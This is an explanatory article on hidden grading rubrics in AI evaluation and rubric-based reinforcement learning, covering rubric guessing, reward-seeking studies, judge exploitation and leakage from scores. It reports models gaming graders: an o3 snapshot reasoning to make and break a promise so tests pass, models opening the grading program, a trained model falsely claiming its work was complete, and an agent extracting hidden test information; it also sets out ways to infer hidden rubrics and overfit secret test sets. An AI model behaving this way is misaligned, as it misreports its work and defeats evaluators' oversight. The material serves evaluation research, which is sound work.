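The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of the tasks, though newer models may well do better. On the tasks where it scored zero, it missed the point of the task but still met about 60% of the second-tier criteria, which it had never seen and which reward things like thoroughness and use of the data.

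A model that could read the mandatory criteria would learn that the engineer's goals must not depend on other people, and could probably work out why. The task would then test whether it can write a plan to a specification. Maloo argues that even a general instruction to consider adversarial dynamics would have this effect. The tasks needed a round of rewriting because some background files accidentally gave similar help. For instance, one file described a contract's terms as "Surprisingly loose", and another gave a figure that the model was supposed to calculate.

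Maloo did not run the tasks with hints, so nobody knows how far hints would raise the scores. If the scores stayed low, the models would lack more than the ability to notice the problem. The case for secrecy is strong either way, because a high score from a model that had read the criteria would not show whether it notices problems unaided. Maloo has nonetheless published the dataset with the experts' notes on what each task is really about. The criteria are therefore public, though absent from the prompt, and 34 of the tasks allow the model to search the web.

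### How well models guess a rubric

A model that cannot see the criteria may still be able to infer them from the task. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to estimate how well. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one response to the other. Experts then wrote a rubric for each task from the instruction alone, so in principle anyone who read the instruction carefully could have arrived at the same criteria.

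The researchers asked models to choose the better response in each pair, using either their own rubric or the experts' rubric. Random guessing would be right half the time. Gemini 3 Pro was right 60.4% of the time with its own rubrics and 82.5% with the experts'. Across seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the experts' rubrics. Having a model write more rubrics for the same task, or revise the one it had, made little difference.

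Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the experts' criteria appeared in rubrics from five automated methods. The share ranged from 26% to 54%, and the method with the highest share started from broad categories that people had supplied. Between 54% and 76% of the methods' criteria matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. The researchers call these criteria hallucinated, which seems harsh because the experts listed only what they considered essential, so an extra criterion could still be reasonable.

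The models were worst at criteria that the instruction implied but did not state. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", with no interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic on whatever rate the response had assumed, so it favoured a response that made up a rate of 3% over one that asked. This is close to the weakness that Maloo measures, and it appears even when the model's only task is to think about criteria.

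These figures probably understate how well a model can prepare for a hidden rubric. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs in which the worse response looked better on the surface, or the task was unusually complex. They also tested how well models write rubrics, and a model can meet a criterion without being able to list it. For example, most people who explain blockchain to their grandparents avoid jargon without writing down a rule about it.

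Cuadron and Gupta found a similar result in programming. They had four models write tests from the written specification of a request, without seeing any solution. The developers' correct code passed the models' tests in only 30% to 56% of cases. The models had evidently guessed at requirements the real tests did not impose, although the specifications were supposed to contain everything a programmer needed to know.

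A model can benefit from acting on an imperfect guess at the criteria. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) examines whether changing a response to satisfy a model-written rubric also raises its score on an expert's rubric. For responses from GPT-5.6-Terra, most of the rubric-writing methods led to some improvement in the expert score. A model could therefore draft its own rubric, revise its answer to fit and gain marks on criteria it has never seen. Much of that gain may be legitimate, since asking what a good answer needs is a sensible way to work.

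### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model may also do what it believes the grader rewards, even when the user wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards helpfulness, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one that aims to help the user.

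The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. If each copy then behaves as it has learned the grader prefers, the difference between them measures reward-seeking. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test.

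They applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
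|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

After reading documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, the late snapshot broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. This suggests it already behaved as though finishing was what counted. In one transcript, although nothing in the task had described a grader, it reasoned that a grader would run the tests, that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and that it should therefore make the promise and break it.

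The same happened with trivial choices, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Later snapshots from training were more likely to follow the grader's supposed taste over that of users or company leaders. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also raised its average shift towards the grader's preference in one coding habit from 33 to 86 percentage points.

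The snapshots are from an older model and had no safety training, so these rates do not carry over to current models. The effect was also weaker and less consistent in two of the four main coding tests. But Højmark and colleagues cite two signs of the same behavior elsewhere. Anthropic reported that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. The evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test set.

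When an evaluator hides the rubric from a model like this, the model answers according to its guess at the rubric. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it will often guess wrong about the less obvious criteria. With the savings question, for example, a model that guessed the rubric rewarded giving a number might invent an interest rate, which would serve the user badly and lose marks.

Students have long tried to work out what their examiners want. Miller and Parlett interviewed final-year students at the University of Edinburgh for *Up to the Mark* (1974), a study of how students approached examinations. Some, whom they called cue-seekers, questioned staff about the coming papers and tried to find out what interested the examiners. Cue-conscious students noticed hints but did not seek them out. Cue-deaf students relied on working hard. The cue-seekers tended to get the best degrees,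 though the study was small and able students may be better at picking up cues.

Secrecy gave an advantage to the Edinburgh students who were good at finding things out, and a hidden rubric may do the same for models that are good at guessing what graders like. A model usually can't question its examiner during a single attempt, but it may have other ways to learn the criteria. The o3 snapshots searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of the trials on the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking.

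Whether picking up on cues spoils the evaluation depends on what the cues are about. In Maloo's tasks they concern the situation, and spotting the engineer's old lawsuit is part of doing the job well. Cues about the grader's preferences can spoil the evaluation, because a model can use them without being good at the task, just as a student can know an examiner's tastes without understanding the subject.

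### Which criteria secrecy protects

Hiding a criterion makes a difference only if the model would be more likely to meet it after reading it. Suppose the model has a chance p of meeting a criterion unseen and q of meeting it once it has read it. Disclosing the criterion then raises the expected score by

**the criterion's share of the total weight × (q − p)**

For generic criteria such as clarity, a polite tone or a sensible length, p is already high in a capable model, so hiding them protects little. The vault answer from *HelpBench*, written without access to the rubric, earned every point for order, length and tone but only 11 of the other 30 points. Disclosure could have added up to 19 points, all from the criteria about deleting files securely.

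Secrecy matters most for criteria that are specific, unexpected, and easy to meet once known. A model that reads "explain that the originals can be recovered" can add a sentence saying so, even if it would not have thought of the problem. The same is true of the rule that the engineer must be able to meet every goal alone. If a criterion is hard to meet even for a model that has read it, q stays low and disclosure changes the score much less.

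Models can also fail to anticipate criteria that are obvious in principle. The agents rebuilding the data table had the original code and could have found all 222 behaviours in it, but without the tests they missed dozens. It is therefore better to measure p and q than to guess them. A procedure from Mahmoud and colleagues would work for this. They put each question to the model alone, then again with the rubric and an instruction to follow the criteria closely without mentioning them. They use the two scores to see how far a model has absorbed a rubric in training, but an evaluator could compare the results for each criterion to find out which are worth hiding.

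*RubricRAG* (2026) found that models wrote weak rubrics when given only the question. When they could also read human-written rubrics for similar questions, their own came closer to the human version and missed fewer of its criteria. Hidden criteria may therefore become easier to guess as rubrics for similar tasks become available, even if nobody discloses the hidden rubric itself.

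## Training against a rubric the model never reads

A developer can teach a model criteria it never reads by using rubric scores as the reward in training, a method called rubric-based reinforcement learning.

### How a score teaches a criterion

Several experiments use training questions from RubricHub, a widely used dataset of rubrics written by language models. One question is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. *Rubric Dropout* reproduces the question's rubric, which has 16 criteria. Some cover facts, such as the usual age range of 1 to 4 years. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity".

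Training on such a question goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers, typically 8 or 16, without seeing the rubric.
2. A judge checks every answer against every criterion, and the training program turns the verdicts into a weighted score.
3. The program compares the answers with one another. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
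4. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose four answers score 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The average is 0.45, and the advantages are about −0.9, −0.9, 0.3 and 1.5. If only the last answer mentions ligament laxity, the adjustment makes that phrase more likely, along with everything else in the answer. One comparison can't show whether the phrase raised the score. Over thousands of questions, though, features that raise scores appear in the better answers more consistently than accidental features do.

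A criterion has no effect on the comparison between answers if all of them meet it or none does. The model therefore learns most easily what it already does some of the time. In a small training run by Rao and Callison-Burch, the model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed some about content and facts.

Mahmoud and colleagues saw the biggest change in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor. Before training, their model met 26% of the criteria that required a disclaimer. Afterwards it met 60%, though its prompts never included such a criterion. For criteria that required a specific factual statement, the share rose from 21% to 34%.

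A model can also learn from a rubric indirectly, by imitating a teacher model that reads it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave the rubric only to a larger model and trained a smaller model to imitate the larger one. In one version, the small model copied the teacher's finished answers. In the other, it wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Both versions worked better on all three benchmarks when the teacher could see the rubric.

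### Mistakes by the judge

A model in training also learns what the judge will wrongly accept. When Wang and colleagues followed the copying version with reinforcement learning, the model increasingly claimed to have done the work. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it declared that the derivation was complete, was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. By the end of training, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's science answers for such claims. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions not to credit these claims, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The version trained on next-word probabilities rarely made such claims. The search flagged 1.7% of its answers, and the average score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 on regrading.

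Mahmoud and colleagues measured such errors systematically. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions from RubricHub. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and weak model, as the training judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with stronger models on about 92% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

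The training score is the score the model is trained to raise. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics to produce a reference score. Only the judges differed, so any gap between the two scores had to come from the judging.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then calculated

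**exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits**

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the whole panel rejected about two thirds of what the model had supposedly just learned. The rise in this share is more informative than its level, because a judge that makes random mistakes will give some undeserved credit even to a model that has learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses. The share rose similarly in versions of the model two and four times as large, so the smallest model's lack of ability does not explain the rise.

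The mistaken credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a multi-part requirement, when it only implied the required point, or when it made a related point instead. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

The panel is not clearly a better judge than GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with medical experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, the panel models scored 79.7 to 80.9, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The panel's main advantage may be its independence, since training had adapted the model being graded to one judge's mistakes and not to the panel's.

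*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers more direct evidence that faulty judging can cause the training score to diverge from real quality. In its experiments, researchers gave a judge known biases and could then reliably reproduce this divergence.

### Some of the learning is real

Mahmoud and colleagues' model improved even with the weak judge, its reference score in medicine rising from 0.25 to 0.38 before slipping to 0.36. They also tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model began at 0.214, reached 0.293 after 200 steps with the weak judge, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

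A second measurement, the self-internalization gap, tests whether the model's ordinary answers come to resemble the ones it writes when it can read the rubric. The researchers put the rubric in the prompt and had the model write ten answers to each question. The same model then calculated how probable each answer was with the rubric in the prompt and without it. Probabilities are on a logarithmic scale and averaged over tokens, the word fragments that models read and write:

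**gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric**

The gap is calculated without a judge. It is normally negative, because an answer written with the rubric is more probable when the rubric is present. It moves towards zero as the model becomes more likely to write such answers without the rubric.

In each of the four main training runs, the gap and the reference score correlated at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both climb and level off will correlate strongly whatever the reason, so the timing is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising long after that, with no sign of a problem.

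Absorbing the criteria is therefore partly real learning. If the model had learned only to fool the judge, there would have been no reason for its ordinary answers to become more like those it writes when following the rubric. A model that learns from a rubric to explain when a symptom needs urgent care has still acquired a useful habit.

Even after training, however, the model lacked most of the advantage it would have gained from reading the rubric. Before any training, it scored 0.75 on the medical test questions when it could read their criteria and 0.25 when it could not. Training with the weak judge closed about a quarter of that gap in medicine and about a sixth of the corresponding gap in science. The test questions had their own rubrics, which the model had not trained on. It had learned what such rubrics usually reward, but not which facts each new one required.

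### Gaps in the rubric

The reference score and the self-internalization gap both use the rubric as the standard, so neither can reveal anything the rubric leaves out. To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers, first with the rubric and then without it. They used the medical run with the strong judge, where bad judging was the smallest problem. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

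The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. The model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more claims, including more false ones.

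*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model on the same medical data and got an even more lopsided result. Answers grew from about 2,400 characters to 9,200, and a judge with no rubric preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 3.1% of the time. The researchers compare an ordinary rubric score to a search engine's recall, the share of the relevant material it finds. The score has no counterpart to precision, the share of results that are relevant. When they also rewarded the share of sentences that were correct and necessary, the trained model won 68.0% of comparisons. Its answers averaged about 3,500 characters, and its rubric coverage fell only from 35.7% to 32.5%.

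These rubric-free judges still get instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt lists the qualities in the table and tells the judge to look especially hard for false claims, so the judge tends to penalize long answers that contain mistakes. Results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. When Ryu and colleagues switched to a different prompt, the win rate of one variant of their method rose from 14.3% to 65.2%. They don't report how the model trained with the ordinary rubric score did under the second prompt.

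*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checks this result with another prompt and two other judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. In science they disagreed, preferring the untrained model in 1% and 90%. In creative and other writing, both overwhelmingly preferred the trained model. The harm is therefore well established for medical advice, but not for every kind of task.

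### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, traces much of the harm to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for a serious omission with easy points. *Rubrics as Rewards*, which helped to establish the training method, tells rubric writers to label a criterion "Essential" if failing it invalidates the response. But under the usual weighted sum, a response that fails an essential criterion loses only that criterion's points.

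The researchers measured this incentive before training a model, by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from a harmless paraphrase. A model could therefore drop the key advice, add a medical term and get a higher reward.

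They then trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is its score on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is its score on criteria that groups of physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. All the trained versions below started from the same medical rubrics.

| How the training used the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
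|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same wording, in groups whose criteria must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same wording, one overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone was not the cause.

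Grouping criteria so that they count only when all are met reduces the reward for meeting isolated criteria and increases the reward for finishing a nearly complete group. Suppose four criteria have equal weight and the model's chances of meeting them are independent. In a weighted sum, a given improvement in the chance of meeting one criterion always raises the expected score by the same amount. In a group worth the same total, the increase depends on the chances of meeting the other three. It is half as large as in the sum if the model meets each of those half the time (4 × 0.5³), and nearly three times as large if it meets each of them 90% of the time (4 × 0.9³).

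This is good evidence that addition causes some of the damage, because the wording of the criteria did not change. But grouping recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single overall score recovered less than 40%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the rest largely to the addition that remains between groups. The results do not fit that explanation very well, because a version with one group, which leaves nothing to add, reached only 36.9. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points.

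Omissions from the rubric probably account for part of the remainder. Ryu and colleagues' results suggest that the two problems make each other worse. When they added two general criteria to each rubric, one against unnecessary material and one against factual errors, the trained model still won only 4.3% of comparisons. Two more criteria have little effect on a sum of about thirty. Measuring precision separately worked much better, even when they just averaged it with coverage. With averaging, precision was high (55.3%), but the model lost much of its coverage (26.2%, against 32.5% with a formula that requires both to be high).

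*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports the same kind of trade-off within rubrics. As the total score rose during training, the scores for some aspects of quality steadily fell.

### Hiding part of the rubric from the training

In Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, reward hacking appears as overfitting to one fixed version of a rubric. An obvious response is to keep changing the version. *Rubric Dropout* does this by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at every training step, with 30% to 50% working best. The reward becomes

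**R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ ÷ Σ mₖwₖ**

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it does not. All the answers to a question face the same criteria within a step, so their scores remain comparable. Exposure control in adaptive tests, which limits how often any one question appears, has a similar purpose.

On average, dropout pushes the model in the same direction as the full rubric, but it adds noise. The noise is greatest for an answer that leads its group because of a single criterion. An answer that is better on many criteria keeps its lead whichever criteria are missing. The researchers offer this as an intuition about why the method helps, not as an established mechanism.

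They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the reference scores. They tested the models on the hard questions from HealthBench and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Without dropout, the largest model's reference score on HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak. By that stage, every science answer ran to the maximum length, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

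Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the largest model still lost 18.0 points from its peak with 30% of criteria removed and 16.4 points with 50% removed. Its average reference score over the last 200 steps was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without, a 7-point gain that was the largest in the study. On HealthBench, the largest gain was 3 points.

The peaks hardly changed. A developer who could afford to check the reference score regularly would do better to stop training near the peak and keep that version of the model. Dropout is more useful to developers who can't afford regular checks, since the stronger judge cost about twenty times as much per word.

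The HealthBench gains may also be partly due to chance. The researchers ran most settings only once. The exception was the middle-sized medical model with 50% dropout, whose two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%. Without dropout that model averaged 23.2%, so the 3-point gain appeared in only one of the two runs. The larger gains on ResearchQA are harder to attribute to chance.

Repetition within a rubric weakens the method. Three of the 16 criteria for nursemaid's elbow concern the age after which it becomes rare. If each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time, and otherwise at least one still rewards the same statement. The researchers therefore tried removing similar criteria as a block. This raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the comparisons they report, although block removal scored lower than individual removal in an earlier pair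 of runs.

### What a score can measure after training

If an evaluator grades a model with the same rubric and judge that trained it, the score mainly shows how well the model learned to satisfy that rubric and judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, seven medical training runs with different reward rules ended with training scores between 97.3% and 98.0%. Their reference scores on HealthBench ranged from 27.0% to 30.1%, and the run with the highest training score did not have the highest reference score. A developer can use a training score to check that training is working, but not to tell a good model from one that has learned shortcuts.

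A fresh rubric in the same style is a better test, because the model hasn't trained on it and so can't have learned its particular facts. It can show whether the model's habits carry over to new questions and, with a different judge, expose answers that succeed only by exploiting the old judge's mistakes. But it has the same omissions as the old rubric, so it can miss bad habits that also carry over. Mahmoud and colleagues used test questions with fresh rubrics from RubricHub, and those rubrics still gave higher scores to the longer and less accurate answers.

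Even when the test rubrics are new, comparisons between models can be unfair if one model was trained against rubrics in the same style. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on nearly 17,000 ResearchQA questions and tested it on 500 others. It matched the score of GPT-5, a far more capable general model that had not gone through their training. The small model may well have become good at answering research questions, but we can't tell from the score how much of its success came from that skill and how much from learning what ResearchQA's rubrics tend to reward.

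A rubric that other people built independently gives stronger evidence, much as the national NAEP test did for gains on state tests. Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment provides this kind of evidence, since scores rose on HealthBench. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) also found that models trained with rubrics for general conversation did better than the original models on HealthBench's hard questions.

Rubrics written by different people can still have similar gaps. About 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics rewards including something, which gives long answers an advantage there too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, coverage and appropriateness, both from HealthBench, moved in opposite directions for the same model. An independent rubric is most useful if it checks what the training rubric covers poorly, such as whether the answer is easy to act on.

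Tests with a single correct answer avoid the problem of style. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trained a model with rubrics based on scientific documents and found gains on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and smaller gains on two mathematics tests. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training in science raised the smaller model's GPQA score from 41.1% to 44.7%, but training in medicine lowered its score on an exam modeled on medical licensing tests from 65.2% to 62.6%. These tests can show whether a model knows more, but they don't measure whether it gives a worried parent the right advice in the first sentence.

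An evaluator who keeps a rubric secret may not know how closely it resembles the ones a developer trained on. The science part of RubricHub draws on ResearchQA, and *Rubric Dropout* reports that 335 of the 703 questions in ResearchQA's validation set were also in the paper's training data, though with different criteria. The paper excludes these questions from its reported results, which was possible only because both datasets were open to inspection.

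## What scores and comments give away

An evaluator who keeps the questions and criteria secret can still reveal something about them by returning a total score, a list of verdicts or written comments after each attempt. Over several attempts, a developer or an agent working alone can use this feedback to work out what the rubric rewards.

### Counting the information

One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a rubric has ten pass-or-fail criteria of equal weight. The total score can take 11 values, from 0 to 10, so it carries at most log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits. Ten separate verdicts can come out in 1,024 ways, so they carry up to 10 bits. Written comments can carry more, and may even state a criterion.

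These figures are upper limits. If the model meets each criterion half the time, totals near five are much more common than totals near zero or ten, and a total carries about 2.7 bits on average. A criterion the model always meets adds nothing to either figure.

Unequal weights can make a total reveal more. With weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of verdicts would produce a different total, so the total would reveal all ten verdicts. Real rubrics reuse a few weights, so different combinations can produce the same total. For the vault rubric from *HelpBench*, the 43-point total carries at most 5.5 bits of information, while the 14 verdicts carry up to 14 bits.

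The number of bits in a reply doesn't measure how useful it is. Learning that an answer failed criterion 7 is of little use to a developer who doesn't know what that criterion is, but a comment that the answer should have mentioned file recovery shows exactly what to add.

### Working out the weights

A developer who receives only totals can still experiment. The simplest method is to add one feature to an answer, such as a warning or a summary, and see how the score changes. In general, the score is

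**score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ**

where xᵢ is 1 if the answer has feature i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. Each graded answer supplies one equation. If the weights are fixed and the answers combine the features in different enough ways, m answers are sufficient to solve for m weights. A developer therefore needs about as many submissions as there are criteria.

This assumes that the developer can list the possible criteria and tell which ones each answer meets. A criterion missing from the list stays unknown, and each irrelevant feature on the list normally requires another submission. The search can go faster if only a few features count. For example, if exactly one of 64 candidates earns points, a developer can find it in six submissions by including half of the remaining candidates in each one.

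Noise in the grading slows this down. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), three gradings of the same submission by the same model differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. Suppose a single grading has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A criterion worth 5 of 43 points changes the score by 11.6 percentage points, so grading one version that meets it and one that doesn't, once each, would usually reveal it. A 1-point criterion changes the score by only 2.3 percentage points, and the developer would need about 14 gradings of each version to be reasonably sure of it.

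The same experiment found a much larger difference between judges. On average, 28 points separated the highest and lowest average scores that different judges gave a model's work. But a judge that is always harsh does not slow the developer down, because the harshness cancels out when the developer compares two scores from that judge. Switching judges at random would hide more, but nobody could then use the scores to compare models.

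A clear rubric removes much of the noise from scores. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had several models grade open-ended exam answers using explicit rubrics that included the official answer. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for only 0.2%. Reliability fell sharply when Lin removed the official answer. Making grading more consistent therefore also makes each score more informative to somebody trying to reconstruct the rubric.

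Averaging over many questions protects some criteria much better than others. If *HelpBench* returned only an average over its 450 questions, meeting one more 5-point criterion in the vault question would raise the average by less than 0.03 points. Noise would normally hide a change that small, unless the evaluator reused old grades for unchanged answers and reported several decimal places. Averaging doesn't protect the criteria that all the rubrics share, because a developer who improved the tone of every answer could see the effect in the average almost immediately.

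### Adaptive overfitting

A developer can also raise a score without learning any of the criteria, by repeatedly keeping changes that happen to do well on the test's particular questions. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even when the questions are secret, because the developer needs only the scores to decide which changes to keep.

Suppose a test has n questions, drawn at random from all the questions it is meant to represent. If a developer chooses k models before seeing any scores, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). If the developer instead uses earlier scores to choose each new model, the error can grow as √(k / n). For 1,000 questions and 100 models, these formulas give about 0.07 and 0.32, ignoring constants.

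Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that produces the faster growth. It applies to a test of yes-or-no questions with hidden answers:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that scored better than half.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on these questions by luck, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 questions and 100 random lists, the vote would score about 57% and the best single list about 54%. With 1,000 lists, the vote would score about 71% and the best single list about 55%. On fresh questions, the vote and the individual lists would all score about 50%.

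### The reusable holdout

A holdout is a set of test cases that a developer keeps out of training and uses to check a model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how quickly reuse can make a holdout unreliable. Its experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. An imaginary analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into one model. The model's accuracy on the holdout was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%.

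Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the training set freely but answers all questions about the holdout itself. For each model, it does the following:

1. It calculates the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training score. The analyst already knew that number and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
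3. If they are further apart than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst cannot find the exact point where the reply changes. With a threshold of 4 points, a model that scored 74% in training and 73% on the holdout would usually get the reply 74%. A model that scored 85% in training and 74% on the holdout would get a reply near 74% and use up part of the budget.

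Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every reply is within a chosen distance of the model's true score until the budget runs out. The holdout size this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries and roughly with the square root of the budget. An analyst can therefore check an enormous number of models as long as few of them overfit. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout's reports stayed within about 4 points of the true scores. Dwork and colleagues used less noise there than their proof requires, so the guarantee does not strictly cover that result.

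Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument, connected to the count of bits above. If the replies so far total b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible histories, and each leads to one next choice of model. The chance of a badly misleading score is then at most 2ᵇ times the chance for a model chosen in advance. The chance for a model chosen in advance shrinks exponentially as the test grows, so a large test's scores can stay reliable after many bits of replies, but not an unlimited number.

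To use Thresholdout with rubrics, an evaluator would need practice questions that the developer can grade freely and hidden questions of the same kind. The practice rubrics would reveal the style of the hidden rubrics.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own method needs no practice set. It is designed for competitions, where people mainly want to know the best score so far. The organiser picks a step size, say 2 points, and treats each submission in the same way:

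1. Calculate its score on the hidden test.
2. If the score beats the best reported score by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

If four successive submissions score 61.3, 62.1, 64.9 and 63.0, the developer sees 62, 62, 64 and 64. A score between 0 and 100 can improve by 2 points at most 50 times, so most replies repeat an old number and reveal very little.

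With a suitable step, the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), whatever the developer does. For n = 1,000 questions and k = 100 submissions, that is about 0.17, again ignoring constants. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even when the submissions are chosen in advance.

Another version of the Ladder sets its step automatically, reporting a new best only if a submission improves on the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary scores of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, became badly misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed small. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Little overfitting had occurred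 in that contest, so this result shows only that the Ladder did no harm there.

Most of the protection comes from the requirement to beat the previous best, and rounding alone provides much less. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which hides almost nothing. Blum and Hardt's attack still works in theory when scores are rounded as coarsely as 1/√n, or about 3 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions.

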